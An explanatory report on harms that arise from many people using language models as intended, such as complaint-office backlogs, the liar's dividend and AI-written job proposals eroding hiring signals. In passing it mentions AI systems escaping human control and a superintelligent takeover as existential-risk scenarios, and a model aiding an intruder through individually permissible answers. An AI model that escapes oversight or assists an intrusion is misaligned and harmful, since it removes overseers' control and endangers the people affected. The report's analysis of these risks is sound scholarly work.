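# Indirect societal harms of large language models and how well harm taxonomies cover them

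## Language models, harm and the usual division of risks

Large language models are AI systems that produce text in reply to instructions. Discussions of the harm they might do usually start with people using a model to hurt others or a model going wrong. Some harms instead arise when many people use a model as its makers intended and get what they asked for, but their combined use changes how people communicate or how an institution works.

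A hypothetical public office handles complaints about housing benefit. It can answer 1,000 complaints a week, receives about 950, and promises a reply within four weeks. Then chatbots become common, and people with good grievances who had lacked the words or the time to write them down use a chatbot to send clear, accurate letters. The office now receives 1,200 complaints a week. All of them are valid, but the backlog grows by 200 a week and after twenty weeks reaches 4,000, which is four weeks' work. From then on every reply is late, including replies to people who have never used a chatbot.

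Nobody in this story has done anything wrong, and each letter does some good on its own. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026), a guideline for public agencies, describes AI help with writing complaints as a benefit to both sides, since vulnerable people can put a complaint into words and the agency can understand it. Withdrawing any one letter would make little difference, because the people behind it in the queue would hear back only about ten minutes sooner. The office in the story and its figures are imaginary, but real offices face similar pressure. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman, who looks into complaints about EU bodies, handled 54% more complaints in 2025 and attributed the increase partly to AI tools that had suggested the office to people.

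This report is about how harms of this kind come about, how good the evidence is that they are happening, and whether the lists of AI harms that governments, companies and researchers work from include them. A few terms need defining first.

### What a language model does and what an agent adds

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers have trained on very large amounts of text and that produces text in reply to instructions. The network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives passages of text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. When a prediction is off, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,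 Clare et al., 2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. More than 100 experts helped to produce the report, a survey of the science that a summit of governments requested in 2023.

The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet follow instructions well. To improve this, developers use a second stage called post-training, in which they train the model further on chosen examples and then reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with harder problems but uses more computing power. People usually use these models as part of a larger product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and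 other software.

Because language models can be used for many tasks, a single technology can reach many institutions at about the same time, and most of those institutions had no part in the decision to release it. The same model can draft complaints, job applications, school essays and objections to a planning permit, without anyone having to build a separate tool for each.

An agent is a language model system that can also use tools and take actions. A chatbot responds to each request from the user. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, explains that the user instead gives an agent a task of several steps, and the system inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents on its own. Developers make this possible by adding software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. In the complaints case, a chatbot writes the letter,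 but the complainant still has to find the right office, attach the receipts and fill in the form. An agent could do those things too, and write again if no answer came.

### How many people use them

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, reported at least 700 million weekly users for the leading AI systems. The difference between these figures is not a growth rate, because the first is one company's count and the second is a minimum for several companies. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Any effect that depends on mass use should therefore appear in some countries years before others.

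Agents have far fewer users, but the number is climbing quickly. In early June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex, an agent the company first built for programmers. About a fifth were other office workers, who used it for reports, spreadsheets and contracts, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. By late September, Codex and a second product, ChatGPT Work, together had over 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcements. That is roughly 3% of OpenAI's weekly users.

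Counting users misses part of the change, because each person is also producing more. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in the week. They also found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens (the fragments of text that models work in) in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's legal staff are not typical office workers, and much of what an agent generates never reaches another person. But where a harm depends on total volume, growth in output per person matters as much as growth in the number of people.

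### Harm, risk, institution and taxonomy

A harm is a setback to someone's interests compared with a stated baseline. Interests are whatever a person has a stake in, such as health, money, reputation or a timely answer from a public office. A baseline is needed because "worse off" is a comparison, and the choice of baseline can change whether something counts as a harm.

Comparing the complaints office's waiting times today with those before chatbots is easy but can mislead, because queues grow for many reasons. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* reports that rising volumes have led directly to longer waits at many British ombudsman schemes. Volumes can rise because services get worse or because more people learn that they may complain, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute all of that to language models. The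 better baseline is the same office in the same year without chatbots, which researchers have to estimate because nobody can observe it.

The example is also awkward under the second baseline, since the old office kept its four-week promise partly because people with good complaints stayed silent. A late answer is probably better for them than no answer, so they have gained. People who would have written anyway have lost, because they now wait longer. The gains could well outweigh the losses, but the people who wait longer have plainly still been harmed.

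A risk is a harm that may happen, weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Writers on AI often use the two words loosely, and Bengio and colleagues count as risks both harms that people have already documented and others that remain uncertain. They also describe an "evidence dilemma". Models change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may choose measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The unobservable baseline makes this dilemma worse for slow, widely spread effects than for, say, a fraud with a named victim.

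An institution here is a lasting body or set of rules through which people do together what they could not do alone. Courts and complaints offices are institutions, and so are arrangements without a building, such as peer review. Harm to an institution is shorthand for its working less well in a way that harms the people who rely on it. Many of them may never learn the cause of the problems they experience, such as a long delay in their case.

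A harm taxonomy (or overview) is an organized list of the kinds of harm or risk that a technology may bring. A company may use one as a checklist to decide what to test before a release, and an official may use one to decide what to ask the company about. A harm missing from the list can still get attention, but only if someone thinks of it unprompted.

### Misuse and accident

The most common way to order such a list is by what went wrong. Misuse is use of a model by someone who intends harm or knowingly breaks a rule that protects others. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank is misusing it. The definition includes rule-breaking because plenty of misuse involves no malice. For example, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay in an exam that forbids it intends no harm, but breaks a rule that protects the other candidates.

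An accident, which many authors call a malfunction, is harm from a model behaving in a way its makers and users did not intend. The standard example is invented information. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, mentions fabricated laws, misquoted regulations and invented past decisions. A consumer who relies on a complaint letter with such errors may lose a case that an accurate account of the facts would have won.

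This division has lasted because it helps people find remedies. To counter misuse, developers can block accounts and train models to refuse certain requests, and the police can look for the culprit. To prevent accidents, developers can test models before release and correct the faults they find. In both cases there is a bad request or a bad output to examine, and usually someone who can act on it.

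In the imaginary complaints office, a filter that checked every request and every letter would find nothing to stop. The four-week backlog is not an accident under the definition either, although neither the chatbot's makers nor its users intended it, because the definition concerns the model's behaviour and the model behaved as everybody wished. If any unwelcome consequence counted as an accident, the category would include nearly every side effect of every technology, such as traffic jams, and would no longer help engineers find faults they could fix.

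Unlike the imaginary office, real offices receive a mix of sound complaints, padded ones and some that cite invented law. The Financial Ombudsman Service attributes part of its delays to the time caseworkers spend checking them. Better models would reduce that part, which is an accident in the ordinary sense, but not the delay caused by the sheer number of good letters. They might add to that delay, because a more reliable chatbot gives more people reason to write.

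### The third category

Many authors have seen that two categories are too few. Some take a structural perspective and look at how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Bengio and colleagues keep the two familiar categories, malicious use and malfunctions, and add systemic risks. Malicious use includes criminal content such as scams and blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. They define systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy".

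"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in European law, as the authors warn. The EU's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whereas the research sense refers to risks that depend on widespread use. A model that helped one person make a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk in the legal sense, although the danger would not depend on how many other people used it.

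By that definition, the complaints office's late replies are a systemic harm. But the definition is followed by only two, narrower sections, on labour markets and human autonomy. The labour markets section reports no effect on overall employment up to late 2025, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The human autonomy section cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

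Neither heading obviously covers a backlog at an ombudsman's office, and the second includes effects that a single heavy user could suffer even if nobody else had a chatbot. The definition attributes the harm to widespread deployment but does not specify how deployment causes it. It therefore covers both a young copywriter without commissions and a tenant waiting for a reply. Their problems have little in common except that both result from many people using chatbots, and a measure that helped one would probably do nothing for the other.

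## What makes a harm indirect and societal

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), written several years before chatbots became common, Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a general explanation of how such harms arise. They objected that the usual division into misuse and accident covers only the last step in a causal chain, where a person misuses a system or the system fails. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, and a technology can contribute to harm earlier by changing people's incentives and environment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their approach to these earlier steps a structural perspective.

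Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so a government in a crisis had to decide quickly and mobilise either fully or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that arose largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains worked and nobody misused them. They acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

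The perspectives also differ in their counterfactual, meaning the change that would have prevented the harm. For misuse, it is a culprit who lacked the motive or access to the tool, and for accidents, it is a more careful engineer. In both cases, a change in one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead assume that in many situations such a change would barely affect the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

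AI and the structure around it can influence each other. The authors' main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find missiles and submarines, even a government that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI. The authors leave open how plausible this is.

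Structure can also change how people build and use AI. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

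Both kinds of influence could occur in the imaginary complaints office. Letters that take little effort to write lengthen the queue, and the longer queue gives managers a reason to let a model draft the replies.

However, the structural perspective does not by itself define a category of harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, warns that people can examine any risk structurally, including misuse and accidents, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk "is structural". Checking whether a taxonomy includes a harm requires a clearer definition, and three older ideas come close to providing one.

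### Externalities, societal harm and accumulative harm

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and the price leaves it out. A standard example is a factory that pollutes a river and does not pay for the damage downstream. Letters to the complaints office have a similar effect. One letter delays each of the 4,000 people behind it by ten minutes, which adds up to roughly four weeks of waiting, none of it borne by the person who wrote the letter. This is why sensible people keep adding to a problem they would all like solved.

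The concept of an externality is too broad to define indirect societal harm, because externalities can come from one actor or many, and from good or bad behaviour. For example, a single factory can poison a river, and a fraudster also imposes costs on other people.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes harms by whose interests they damage. When a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone in the group. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, here the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people the system never scans. By the same reasoning, a backlog at a complaints office matters to people who have never complained, because they may one day need to.

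Smuha writes that societal harm typically comes from a widespread or repeated practice rather than a single occurrence, so it is hard to make any contributor feel responsible. Each victim's loss may also be too small to justify going to court. But Smuha's examples include a biased system and the deliberate manipulation of voters, which a taxonomy would already cover under accidents or misuse. Smuha also counts only wrongful setbacks as harms, and the complaints office case involves no obvious wrong. Lund, in *Collective Societal Risks*, an interview about an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, comes closer to this case by describing the cumulative effects of entirely lawful AI systems. However, Lund is mainly concerned with design choices such as ranking and nudging, which companies use to steer behaviour, and the complaints office would have a backlog without any such steering.

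The closest fit is accumulative harm, an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. *Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan, 1995) summarises it as harm to a person that many people bring about together, although no one person's action is enough to cause it. No single car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but the exhaust from many cars can make the air unhealthy. The complaints office example fits this idea well, because the harm there also adds up from many small actions. However, the definition does not require the harm to fall on anything shared, and it also covers people who mean to do damage, such as a crowd whose members each send one nasty message.

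*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies accumulation to the most extreme outcomes, human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It describes how smaller disruptions could gradually weaken economies and political institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing on those outcomes instead describes a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The paper compares the gradual process to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. But its illustrative scenario, set in 2040, combines job losses with propaganda, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, so much of what accumulates is misuse. Late replies to housing complaints are also harmful even if they never contribute to a collapse.

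Harm can also build up within one person's use. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is acceptable, but over many sessions the answers may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. This person could be harmed even if nobody else had a chatbot, so the case is of a different kind from the complaints office example.

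### Three tests

This report defines an indirect societal harm as harm to a shared practice, resource or institution that results from many uses together and would remain if any one user or output disappeared. Three tests help to apply the definition. A harm passes the intent test if no user means to cause it or knowingly breaks a rule that protects others, the quality test if the output is good enough for the user's purpose, and the removal test if taking away any one user would change almost nothing.

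Intending a harm is different from foreseeing it. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists degrees that the law distinguishes, from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. A complainant who has read about the backlog and still sends a letter knows that it will delay others but does not send it for that purpose, so the complaint passes the intent test.

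The quality test separates these harms from ones that better models would prevent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that even well-aligned models, which act as people intend, can cause harm by making an action so easy that it overwhelms institutions built for human-scale input. It also describes a model that helps an intruder understand an unfamiliar computer system through a series of individually permissible answers. That case passes the quality test but fails the intent test, since the intruder means to break in.

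In the removal test, "almost nothing" refers to the effect on each person and on the institution, not the sum of those effects. A letter that takes ten minutes from each of 4,000 people does make a difference in total. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the underlying problem with an imaginary group of torturers, each of whom turns a dial that increases the pain of 1,000 victims by an undetectable amount. According to the New Statesman, Parfit concluded that the wrong must lie in what the torturers do together, although the philosopher Jeff McMahan notes that this solution is contentious. The torturers intend the pain, while the complainants intend only to get an answer, but seeing the harm in either case requires considering everyone's actions together.

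Sometimes one extra user does trigger the harm, just as one more car can turn heavy traffic into a jam. The harm can still pass the removal test, because without that car, another would have caused the jam a moment later.

Most real cases, like the delays at the Financial Ombudsman Service, are mixed, so the tests are best applied to the harm that would remain without the misuse and faulty outputs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes a harm as systemic if it exists only in aggregate, and separately records whether someone misused the system. A harm can therefore be coded as both systemic and involving misuse, which would not be possible with three exclusive headings.

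### A lawyer, a benefit claim and a lost job

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files a brief citing cases that do not exist. This is an accident because the output was not good enough for its purpose, though the lawyer's carelessness contributed. If the lawyer knew the cases were invented, it is misuse. Many such briefs can burden a whole court system, since judges who have to check every citation have less time for honest lawyers' cases. One lawyer's restraint would not lift that burden, but the burden still fails the quality test because a model that stopped inventing cases would remove it.

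Suppose someone who is entitled to a disability benefit uses a chatbot to write an accurate and complete claim. The claimant intends no harm, the output is good, and withdrawing the claim would change almost nothing. As long as the agency can keep up, there is no harm for the claim to contribute to, so the tests do not apply. Valid claims can become part of an indirect societal harm only when their number or length exceeds what the agency can process, and even then the claimant is using the benefit system as intended.

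Job loss is less clear-cut. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement among the possible structural effects of AI. It easily passes the intent and quality tests, since the employer wants cheaper copy and the model's copy is good enough. The result of the removal test depends on scale. If one company gave up its chatbot, one copywriter might keep a job, but the overall demand for copywriters would hardly change.

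The copywriters' loss is also mostly their own income, so in Smuha's terms their combined loss is a collective harm rather than a societal one. Economists similarly usually separate losses that come through lower prices from harms such as pollution, because buyers gain what sellers lose. Job loss therefore falls outside the working definition unless it damages something shared, as it could if firms stopped hiring juniors and a profession no longer trained its successors. Taxonomies often treat job loss separately anyway, as the *International AI Safety Report* does in its section on labour markets.

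### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get from the existence of convincing fakes. Someone recorded doing wrong can falsely claim that AI made the recording. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, such claims become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio) have become. A campaign to warn the public about deepfakes could therefore help liars too.

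This case fits the tests only in part. The liar intends to deceive but does not need AI. The people who made the fakes did use AI, for purposes ranging from fraud to jokes and advertising. Their outputs are good enough, and deleting any one of them would leave the doubt in place. The harm also damages people's shared ability to settle a dispute by looking at a recording. Whether it passes the intent test depends on how much doubt the harmless fakes would create on their own, which is hard to estimate.

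Experiments suggest that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a true story fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments conducted between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none of them in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or one of two invented statements that called the story fake. One stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other attacked the politician's opponents.

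When participants had read about the scandal, the statement about uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and in political psychology 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of fakery. When participants had seen the scandal on video, only one of four comparisons showed a clear gain in support, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the attack on opponents in November 2022.

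The effect on belief was less consistent. Three of the experiments found no clear change in whether participants believed the scandal. The last one used a more precise question, and 44% of those who saw no response agreed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw it called fake. Trust in the media did not fall in any of the four experiments that used silence as the comparison.

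The remaining experiment is the most relevant to whether this is a structural harm. It compared the statement about uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention fakes. Calling the story fake beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but beat the plain denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Politicians could already deny stories before deepfakes existed, so fakes may have given liars little new. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that widespread misinformation may have made plain denials more effective. Their design cannot distinguish between these explanations because it varied what the politician said, not how common fakes were. The last participants also took part in the month ChatGPT came out.

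Later studies fill some of these gaps. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a short conference paper, report that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones, a link the earlier experiments did not test. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often mistake genuine videos for deepfakes when they show a leading figure of the viewer's own party in a scandal. These viewers may need little or no prompting from a politician to dismiss a real video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that Schiff and colleagues' video experiments had no apology condition, so a politician caught on film might still do better to call the video fake than to apologise. There is good evidence that politicians can benefit from calling a true written report fake, but much weaker evidence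 that AI has increased this benefit.

Opinion surveys would also miss part of the harm. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers trials before the International Criminal Court, where a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned the voice. The paper argues that such a claim can help the defence without convincing the judges. It might, for example, force the prosecution to spend months proving the recording is real.

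### Whether every harm has structural causes

One objection to this approach is that almost any harm can be traced to structural causes. A fraudster, for example, may have started using chatbots because they are cheap and the police are overstretched. Krueger (2023) criticized the usual division of AI risk into accidents and misuse on similar grounds in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about AI catastrophes that could end humanity or ruin its future. Krueger thinks that most of this risk is structural, like climate change. Calling such a catastrophe an accident makes it sound unforeseeable when developers may have ignored an obvious danger, and calling it misuse implies that someone intended it, although almost nobody wants such an outcome.

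Several commenters defended the old terms. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" makes it sound as if no one in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes argued that people need a way to say whether those who switched on a disastrous AI system wanted the disaster. Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point but maintained that a known side effect is not an accident. In the discussion under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, its author doubted that sorting risks this way was worthwhile, because bad intentions, incompetence and incentives usually occur together.

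These are good reasons not to use "has structural causes" as the test of a category, and the working definition does not. The Uber crash had structural causes, but it fails the removal test because one team could have prevented it by leaving the emergency brake on. One can take a structural perspective on any harm, including a fraud, but only some harms are indirect and societal. Shah's worry about blame still partly applies, because the intent test covers users but leaves open whether a developer foresaw the overloaded offices and should have acted.

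### The disputed baseline

Deciding whether someone is worse off also requires a comparison, and the right comparison is open to dispute. The previous section used the same office without chatbots. *What it means for an event to harm* instead defends a historical account, on which suffering harm means being worse off than before.

A more political objection to both comparisons is that the old practice was often unfair, so measuring losses against it treats an unfair advantage as worth protecting. Suppose that, instead of chatbots, free advisers had helped everyone with a good grievance to write. The office would have received the same 1,200 letters a week and built up the same backlog. Compared with that fairer world, chatbots have harmed nobody, and the office was always too small. The same objection applies to job application letters and school essays, which have long favoured people with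 time and education.

This is a strong argument against remedies that only reduce the number of letters, since those would silence people again, but a weaker one against using the word "harm". Someone who waits an extra month to hear about a damp flat is worse off, even if the shorter wait depended on other people's silence. The working definition therefore leaves out Smuha's word "wrongful", so that calling something a harm does not settle whether anyone was entitled to the old arrangement.

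It helps to state the baseline each time and to check whether the effect still counts as a harm when compared with a fairer one. The backlog does not, which suggests that the remedy is more caseworkers. The liar's dividend probably does, because the old trust in recordings did not depend on keeping anyone silent.

### When the benefits are larger

A last objection is that the benefits may outweigh the losses. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin gives petroleum as a classic source of structural risk, whose effects include rising seas, urban air pollution and belligerent oil states, but adds that it may still prove a net gain for humanity. The letters to the complaints office could also be a net gain.

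Li and colleagues argue that a change in what people do or believe is not by itself a sign of harm, because useful advice is supposed to change people. They say that anyone who alleges a harm has to name a specific bad outcome and show how AI use relates to it. By that standard, having to wait a month longer for a decision could count as a harm, but a change in how people write is not enough on its own.

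A bad outcome of this kind is still a harm even if there is a larger benefit elsewhere. Road deaths are a harm even though most people think cars are worth having, and treating them as a harm led to seat belts rather than a ban on cars.

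## Writing that no longer shows effort or ability

When many people write with AI, one possible harm is that readers can no longer judge writers by what they write.

Readers often value a text partly for the work that went into it. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the word "decoupling" for the separation of a text from the human activity once needed to produce it. Its opening example is from 2022, when fans who had paid $599 for hand-signed copies of a book by Bob Dylan compared photographs online and noticed that the signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature from a template. The signatures looked right, but the buyers had wanted copies that Dylan had signed himself, and the publisher offered refunds. Language models similarly allow people to produce almost any text without the work it used to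 require.

### What the work of writing is for

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish three functions of the work of writing. It is evidentiary when readers use the text to infer something they cannot observe, as when a professor takes a carefully tailored email from a prospective student as a sign of real interest. It is formative when it changes the writer. Teachers set essays partly because students learn by working out an argument, and judges who must give written reasons may think harder about the case. It is constitutive when how a text was produced is part of what the text is. A will, for example, is valid only if someone made it by the procedure the law requires, and many people would not accept a message as an apology if the sender had put no thought into it.

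Some texts have none of these functions. An official at the imaginary complaints office needs to know about the damp and the dates, and an accurate letter provides that information whoever wrote it. The office's problem is the number of letters, not decoupling.

When a text stops being good evidence of effort or ability, teachers, editors and employers notice almost at once, because they still have to make decisions about the people who wrote it. The loss of what people learn by writing takes longer to show, and it falls mainly on writers, especially beginners, and on the institutions that train them. A junior doctor who skips the reasoning that goes into writing up a case may not make the resulting mistakes until years later.

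People may never discover a constitutive loss. In 2023, Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent students a condolence email after a mass shooting at another university, with a note disclosing that ChatGPT had helped to write it. The students were upset, but they might never have known without the note. Writers can lose something too. If a model correctly predicted what a citizen would have told a public consultation, officials would have the same content, but the citizen would have had no part in the decision.

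Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour measure all these losses against how people wrote before generative AI, and they accept that this baseline is open to revision. People will have to argue about whether a given use of AI is more like climbing a mountain with ropes, which still counts as climbing, or like taking a helicopter to the top. Anyone who claims a loss therefore has to explain why the old activity still matters now that there is an alternative.

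That argument is difficult because people can rely on the same text for years without agreeing on its purpose. For example, American courts require government agencies to explain new regulations in detail. One theory is that drafting the explanation forces an agency to deliberate, while another is that the drafting matters only because the effort shows that the agency cares about the policy. Both theories supported the same rule as long as somebody had to do the drafting. If a model does it, the courts have to decide which purpose to preserve, because a substitute that serves one may not serve the other. Likewise, an oral exam used in place of an essay shows a teacher what a student knows but doesn't make the student build and revise an argument.

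Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to restore evidence of effort and ability first, because the people who judge texts feel its loss soonest and often have the power to change the rules. This is a prediction, but they point to employers who now rely more on interviews and work trials, and a news outlet that accepts story pitches only by phone.

### A signal that only able workers can afford

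Writing's function as evidence of effort or ability is the easiest to study, because economists have a standard model for it, called costly signaling. A costly signal is evidence of a quality because people who lack the quality find the signal harder to produce. Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as the example, but it also applies to job applications.

Suppose that a tailored letter takes an able worker 2 units of time and effort and a less able one 6, that being hired is worth 4 of the same units, and that employers hire people who send such letters. An able worker gains 2 by writing one, while a less able worker would lose 2 and so doesn't write one. Since only able workers write letters, employers can use the letters to identify them, even if the letters contain no other useful information.

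This works because the value of the job lies between the two costs. If AI cuts both costs to 0.1, either kind of worker would gain 3.9 by writing a tailored letter while employers still trust them. Everyone therefore writes one, and employers learn nothing from it. If half of all applicants are able, the chance that a tailored letter comes from an able worker drops from 100% to 50%, the same as for an applicant picked at random.

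The effort required doesn't have to fall that far. If AI only halved it, to 1 for able workers and 3 for the rest, both would be below 4 and everyone would still write, even though able workers would need only a third as much effort. Able workers also can't restore the signal by writing without AI, because a letter that took 2 units of effort would look like everybody else's. Sending no letter is risky too, because employers may take a missing one as a bad sign.

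In this model, evidence can also weaken even when nobody has used AI. Employers cannot see how an applicant produced a letter, so its value depends on what they believe about applicants in general. If they come to believe that half of the less able applicants have had a chatbot write a tailored letter, the chance they assign to such a letter coming from an able worker falls to two in three. Their estimate falls for every tailored letter, including those written without AI, and it falls just as far if the belief is mistaken.

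This case passes the three tests for an indirect societal harm. The workers mean no harm and break no rule, the letters are good enough for their purpose, and if one worker gave up the chatbot, employers would have no more reason to trust the other letters. The harm is to a shared means by which employers and able workers find each other. Whether it occurs in practice depends on whether letters did show effort or ability, and whether employers have anything to replace them with.

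### Proposals on Freelancer.com

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure how well a proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score it from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities, including clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. In a small check against human readers, the model's scores differed from a person's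 no more than two people's scores differed from each other. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the application.

Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on a proposal, but that time was informative. The same worker's proposals scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers favored proposals with higher scores, and an increase of one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less.

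From late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and proposals that took longer to write now scored lower. Scores also no longer predicted a five-star rating, though that result rests on only 1,659 hires. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still see which proposals were tailored, but they had less reason to care.

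Comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of the lost signal, because language models also changed programming and the work employers wanted done. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers choose their price and effort and how employers choose among workers. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the worker's price and effort. Then they simulated the same market, except that proposals no longer carried any information.

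In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers relied more on price. Reputation on the platform, country and time of arrival, which employers could also see, together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

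Wages fell by about 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer had to spend effort on proposals. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. The total gain to both sides fell by 1%.

These figures describe a complete loss of the signal, but in the actual market its value fell by about two fifths. "Ability" is also inferred, since nobody tested the workers' programming. The model infers it by assuming, as in Spence's example, that more able workers find it easier to write a good proposal. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports this assumption but does not establish the exact size of the effects.

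### How employers responded

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) comes closer to an experiment, although it uses data from the same platform and so is not fully independent confirmation. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a letter for a particular job with one click. The launch was unannounced, and only workers on certain paid membership plans got access. Employers could not see who had the tool or who had used it.

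Cui and colleagues could therefore compare how the letters of workers with and without access changed after the launch. Their full sample covers 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, a cruder method than Galdin and Silbert's. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters had been the most generic. This narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker letter-writers, as the signalling model would predict.

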